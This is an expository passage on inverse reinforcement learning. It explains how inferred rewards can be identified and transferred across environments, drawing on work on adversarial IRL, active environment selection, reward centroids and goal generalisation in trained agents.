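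An imitation of the old policy would press left in all four cages, so none of these changes can distinguish a liking for the left button from a habit. Putting a barrier in front of the button might, because an animal that wants to press the button would look for a way around, while a copy of its old movements would walk into the barrier.

When there are many candidate rewards, the observer can compute the best policy for each one in every proposed environment. The most useful test environment is the one where following the wrong candidate's policy would lose the most reward.

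### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tried to separate the reward from the dynamics during inference. A shaped reward over states and actions can produce the wrong policy under new dynamics because it still reflects where each action led under the old ones. They call a reward *disentangled* with respect to a set of dynamics if it produces the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set.

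Their solution is to let the reward depend only on the state. To see why this can work, suppose that the true reward r(s) and an inferred reward r′(s) produce the same entropy-regularised policy. Their soft action values in each state can then differ only by some amount f(s), and so do their state values. If every action has a certain outcome, writing out the action values for a move from s to s′ gives

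r′(s) − r(s) + f(s) = γf(s′).

The left side depends only on the present state and the right side only on the next one. If the possible moves connect the states in enough ways, both sides must be constant, so f is constant and the two rewards differ only by a constant. Fu and colleagues call this requirement *decomposability*. An environment that strictly alternates between day and night states does not meet it.

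The algorithm trains a *discriminator*, a network that estimates whether a move came from the demonstrator or from the observer's current policy π. Its estimate is

D = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a|s)),

where f now stands for a learned score, with the form

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g represents the reward, and h is meant to absorb any shaping. Training repeats three steps:

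1. The observer runs the current policy and collects its trajectories.
2. The observer trains the discriminator to tell these trajectories from the demonstrations.
3. The observer improves the policy, using log D − log(1 − D) as its reward.

If training succeeds, the policy matches the demonstrator's and the score f equals the advantage of each action. Fu and colleagues prove that if the environment is also deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, then g equals that reward and h equals the value of the state, each up to a constant. The observer keeps g and discards h.

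In their transfer experiments, Fu and colleagues trained a demonstrator on a known reward, hid that reward from the observer, and used the inferred reward to train a new policy under significantly different dynamics. They report that state-only rewards still produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while methods that ignored shaping failed. In one test, as Rawat and Rust describe it, a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. A policy from generative adversarial imitation learning failed completely, but with the reward inferred by Fu and colleagues' method, the robot learned to crawl. This comparison shows the benefit of having a reward to retrain on. There is more specific evidence for removing the shaping, since rewards without the state-only restriction sometimes just encouraged the robot to copy the demonstrator's old policy.

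These experiments showed in 2017 that an inferred reward could still work after a large change in dynamics, but the guarantee requires strong assumptions. Rawat and Rust point out that economic decisions rarely satisfy them, because people usually care about actions as well as states. If g can also depend on the action, changes in h can offset changes in g, and the ambiguity returns. In the button example, restricting g to states rules out in advance any reward for pressing left, so the observer will conclude that the animal wants food even if it likes the left button.

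### What several environments can identify

An observer who has watched the learner in more than one environment can make fewer assumptions. In the first version of the film example, the slow film's action value is 2 higher than the comedy's. If the service withdraws the second half, the slow film's action value is 7 lower than the comedy's. The immediate rewards are the same in both cases, so the change of 9 must come from the second night. With γ = 0.9, the second night is worth 9/0.9 = 10. The observer can therefore rule out the shaped reward, which made the second night worth nothing.

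For a general problem with n states and k actions, the observer can write the reward formula for an entropy-regularised learner twice. If π₁ and π₂ are the policies in two environments with transition probabilities P₁ and P₂, then

(1/β) log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ Σ P₁(s′|s, a) v₁(s′) = (1/β) log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ Σ P₂(s′|s, a) v₂(s′).

There are nk equations in 2n unknowns, which are the n values of v₁ and the n values of v₂. Adding the same constant to all the unknowns does not affect whether the equations hold, so at most 2n − 1 of the equations can be independent. If 2n − 1 are independent, the reward is known up to a constant. If the two environments are identical, the equations determine only the difference between v₁ and v₂, and the second environment adds no information about the reward.

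According to Rawat and Rust, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves that linearly independent transition matrices across environments guarantee that the inferred reward transfers to new environments, even when it is not fully identified.

With limited data, it also matters how different the environments are. Suppose that in the second environment the service withdraws the second half of the film only 1% of the time. The gap between the two first-night choices then changes by 0.9 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.09. If the observer mismeasures that change by 0.09, the estimated value of the second night will be wrong by 10. With a complete withdrawal, the same error would make the estimate wrong by only 0.1. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen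 and Kamgarpour, 2024) considers how much the environments differ. According to Villin and colleagues' summary of the result, a reward inferred in one environment transfers to another if the parts of the reward that behaviour can reveal overlap enough in the two.

### When the observer chooses the tasks

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a person with a fixed private reward who faces a series of tasks, each with an additional reward that the observer knows. For example, a driver might care about courtesy in every task, while the known reward in one task is for parking in a particular space. Amin and colleagues prove that two private rewards that depend only on the state lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task exactly when they differ by a constant. The scale of the private reward is no longer ambiguous, because the person trades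 it off against rewards of known size.

An observer who can design the tasks can identify a person's private rewards quickly. The observer builds an environment in which the person can either stay in the present state or move permanently to a reference state worth 0, and adds a known reward R(s) for staying in each state. A person with private reward θ(s) stays if θ(s) + R(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative. Each choice halves the range of possible values for θ(s), and one complete demonstration shows the person's choice in every state. If the private rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to estimate all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are.

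In practice, tasks usually come from elsewhere. Amin and colleagues therefore study an observer who proposes a policy for each new task and receives a demonstration only if the policy falls short of the best by more than ε. The observer keeps a region of possible rewards, shaped like a stretched sphere, and acts on the reward at its centre. Each mistake rules out half the region. With d unknown rewards, the observer makes at most

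2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

mistakes, or about 1,065 for d = 10 and ε = 0.1. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than some multiple of d log(1/ε). This bound does not guarantee that the observer ever learns the reward. If every task is the same, one demonstration is enough to avoid further mistakes, and the observer learns nothing more about what the person wants.

### Choosing environments actively

Villin and colleagues study a case between these two. The observer has a fixed list of environments with different dynamics and chooses where to request the next demonstration. For example, a robotics laboratory can easily change an object's friction or weight, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the expert follows the best entropy-regularised policy in whichever environment the observer chooses.

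Their algorithm has two phases:

1. In the warm-up phase, the observer asks for demonstrations in each environment in turn and estimates the reward.
2. In the active phase, the observer repeatedly chooses the environment with the most information still to gain, asks for demonstrations there and updates the estimate.

An environment is informative about a part of the reward if a small change in that part would noticeably change the expert's behaviour. The observer calculates the information gain by dividing the information an environment would add by the information earlier demonstrations supplied. Suppose the observer has 100 units of information about the reward for speed and 1 unit about the reward for safety. An environment that would add 10 units about speed has a gain of 10/100 = 0.1. One that would add half a unit about safety has a gain of 0.5, so the observer chooses the safety environment.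 An environment provides no information about its own shaping terms or about states the expert cannot reach there.

After the warm-up, the largest regret across the listed environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the total number of demonstrated trajectories. This is faster than the usual 1/√N because regret near the optimum depends on the square of the error in the reward. The rate does not depend on the number of listed environments, whereas the bound for taking them in turn gets worse as the list grows. For an environment that is not on the list, there is a further error that no number of demonstrations can remove, because some parts of the reward affect behaviour there but in none of the listed environments.

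In the first experiment, each list contained ten random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every pair of environments in the first list was about equally different, while some pairs in the second were much more alike than others. After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues tested each method in 1,000 other environments. The table shows the largest regret, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

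| Method | Equally different environments | Unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| An earlier method of environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

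Inferring a reward helped only when the demonstrations came from several environments. With a single environment, cloning the expert's policy did better, so a test needs an imitation baseline. Actively choosing the environments for demonstrations helped most when some were nearly identical and others were not, because taking them in turn wasted demonstrations on near-duplicates.

The second experiment used 100 random mazes with three goals. Without a warm-up, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often selected mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that it valued all the ordinary squares equally.

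The version without a warm-up did better in both experiments, but the guarantee covers only the version with a warm-up. Villin and colleagues also cannot compute how long the warm-up must be, because that depends on the unknown reward, so they used a third of the demonstrations for it. All the environments were small enough to solve exactly. A greater obstacle for an observer with checkpoints is that the theory assumes the expert acts optimally in each new environment, and a saved policy may not do so in an environment where it was never trained.

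### Choosing one reward from the feasible set

Sometimes the observer cannot collect more demonstrations and must choose among the rewards that remain. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes planning with the *centroid*, the average of all the rewards in a bounded part of the feasible set. Because a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, the best policy for the centroid also has the highest average return across that part of the set.

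In the original cage, let x be the reward for pressing left and y the reward for food, and suppose that pressing right earns nothing. Pressing left is optimal whenever x + y is at least zero. If x and y must both lie between −1 and 1, the centroid of the remaining region is x = y = 1/3. Each button in the rewired cage is then worth 1/3, because the evidence does not favour either explanation.

However, the result depends on the bounds. If the observer allows the reward for food to range from −2 to 2, the centroid becomes x = 0.17 and y = 0.92, and the best choice is to press right. The observed behaviour is the same in both cases, so this preference for food comes entirely from the observer's choice of bounds.

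### When the learner itself generalises unexpectedly

So far, the learner has had a definite reward that the observer may or may not find. But a program's training reward may not determine what it pursues in other environments. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a new random maze each time. They trained some of these agents further with a different object. They then placed the trained agents in mazes with two objects, often ones that had never been goals, and recorded which object each agent reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

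To test whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score and assumed that the log-odds of choosing one object over another equalled the difference between their scores. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Across 108 agents, the scores correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in 89.7% of the held-out pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never had to compare in training.

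Those preferences reflected more than the latest training reward. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and features from the first stage remained attractive after the second. When both goals shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, and the new feature in the second goal gained less value than it would have without the shared one.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call *latent policy gradients*. It gives each feature a value and raises the values of the goal's features until the goal as a whole reaches a target. In a simplified version, the target is 2 and all values rise equally fast. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. If the next goal is a black cross, cross already has a value of 1, so training adds only 0.5 each to cross and black.

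| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first agent would choose a red ring over a black ring, although its most recent goal was black. An observer who had seen only the second stage would probably predict the opposite. In the full model, the agent learns about some features faster than others, and training on one feature can also change the value of another.

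The full model has 57 parameters for 298 agents, some of which trained with a distracting object in the maze. It predicted their choices better than a version that used only the last stage of training. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it could still predict the choices of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so most of the benefit came from knowing which goals the agent had trained on. The study used one type of network, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent, and the tendency to favour shape may be specific to that type of network.

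For these agents, an inferred reward can do well on one measure of success and badly on another. A policy planned with the exact training reward has no regret under that reward but may predict the agent's choices badly, while a reward that predicts those choices well may lead to a policy with high regret. The observer has to decide beforehand whether to recover the reward that shaped the agent or the goals the agent now pursues.

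### Interpreting a failed prediction

Suppose the observer predicted that the animal would switch to the right button, but the animal keeps pressing the left one. The observer may have inferred the wrong reward, or the animal may have no stable utility that explains its choices in both cages. A simpler possibility is that the animal doesn't know about the rewiring or can't reach the right button. To check this, the observer can disconnect the left button and see whether the animal learns to use the right one.

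If knowledge and ability are not the problem, the observer can apply Brown and Young's test of consistency to the learner's behaviour in new environments. The observer records the learner's choices in many of these environments, fits a new reward to some of the choices and uses it to predict the rest. If the new reward predicts well where the frozen one failed, the learner has a consistent utility and the original inference was wrong. If no single reward predicts the held-out choices, the observer has reason to doubt that the learner has a consistent utility.

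For example, suppose a learner chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Each choice has log-odds of about 1, so under the Boltzmann rule the learner should choose A over C with log-odds of about 2, or 88% of the time. If it usually chooses C, no set of scores can explain all three results. If it chooses A over C 88% of the time but the frozen reward ranked C first, the observer can keep the Boltzmann model but needs a different reward.

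A learner with a stable utility can still fail the second test if the observer has left out something that affects its choices. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a choice between 50 euros for certain and a gamble that pays either 150 euros or nothing. A person may gamble after winning 1,000 euros but take the certain 50 after winning nothing. An observer who ignores past winnings would see inconsistent choices in the same state. When Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory how they would act in a five-step task, ten gave answers that depended on more than the current state and step. They represent this with a function that converts total winnings into subjective value. They also prove that two such functions can fit the same behaviour in one environment but share no optimal policy after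 the dynamics change. Before concluding that a learner has no stable utility, the observer should therefore repeat the test with past rewards included in the state.
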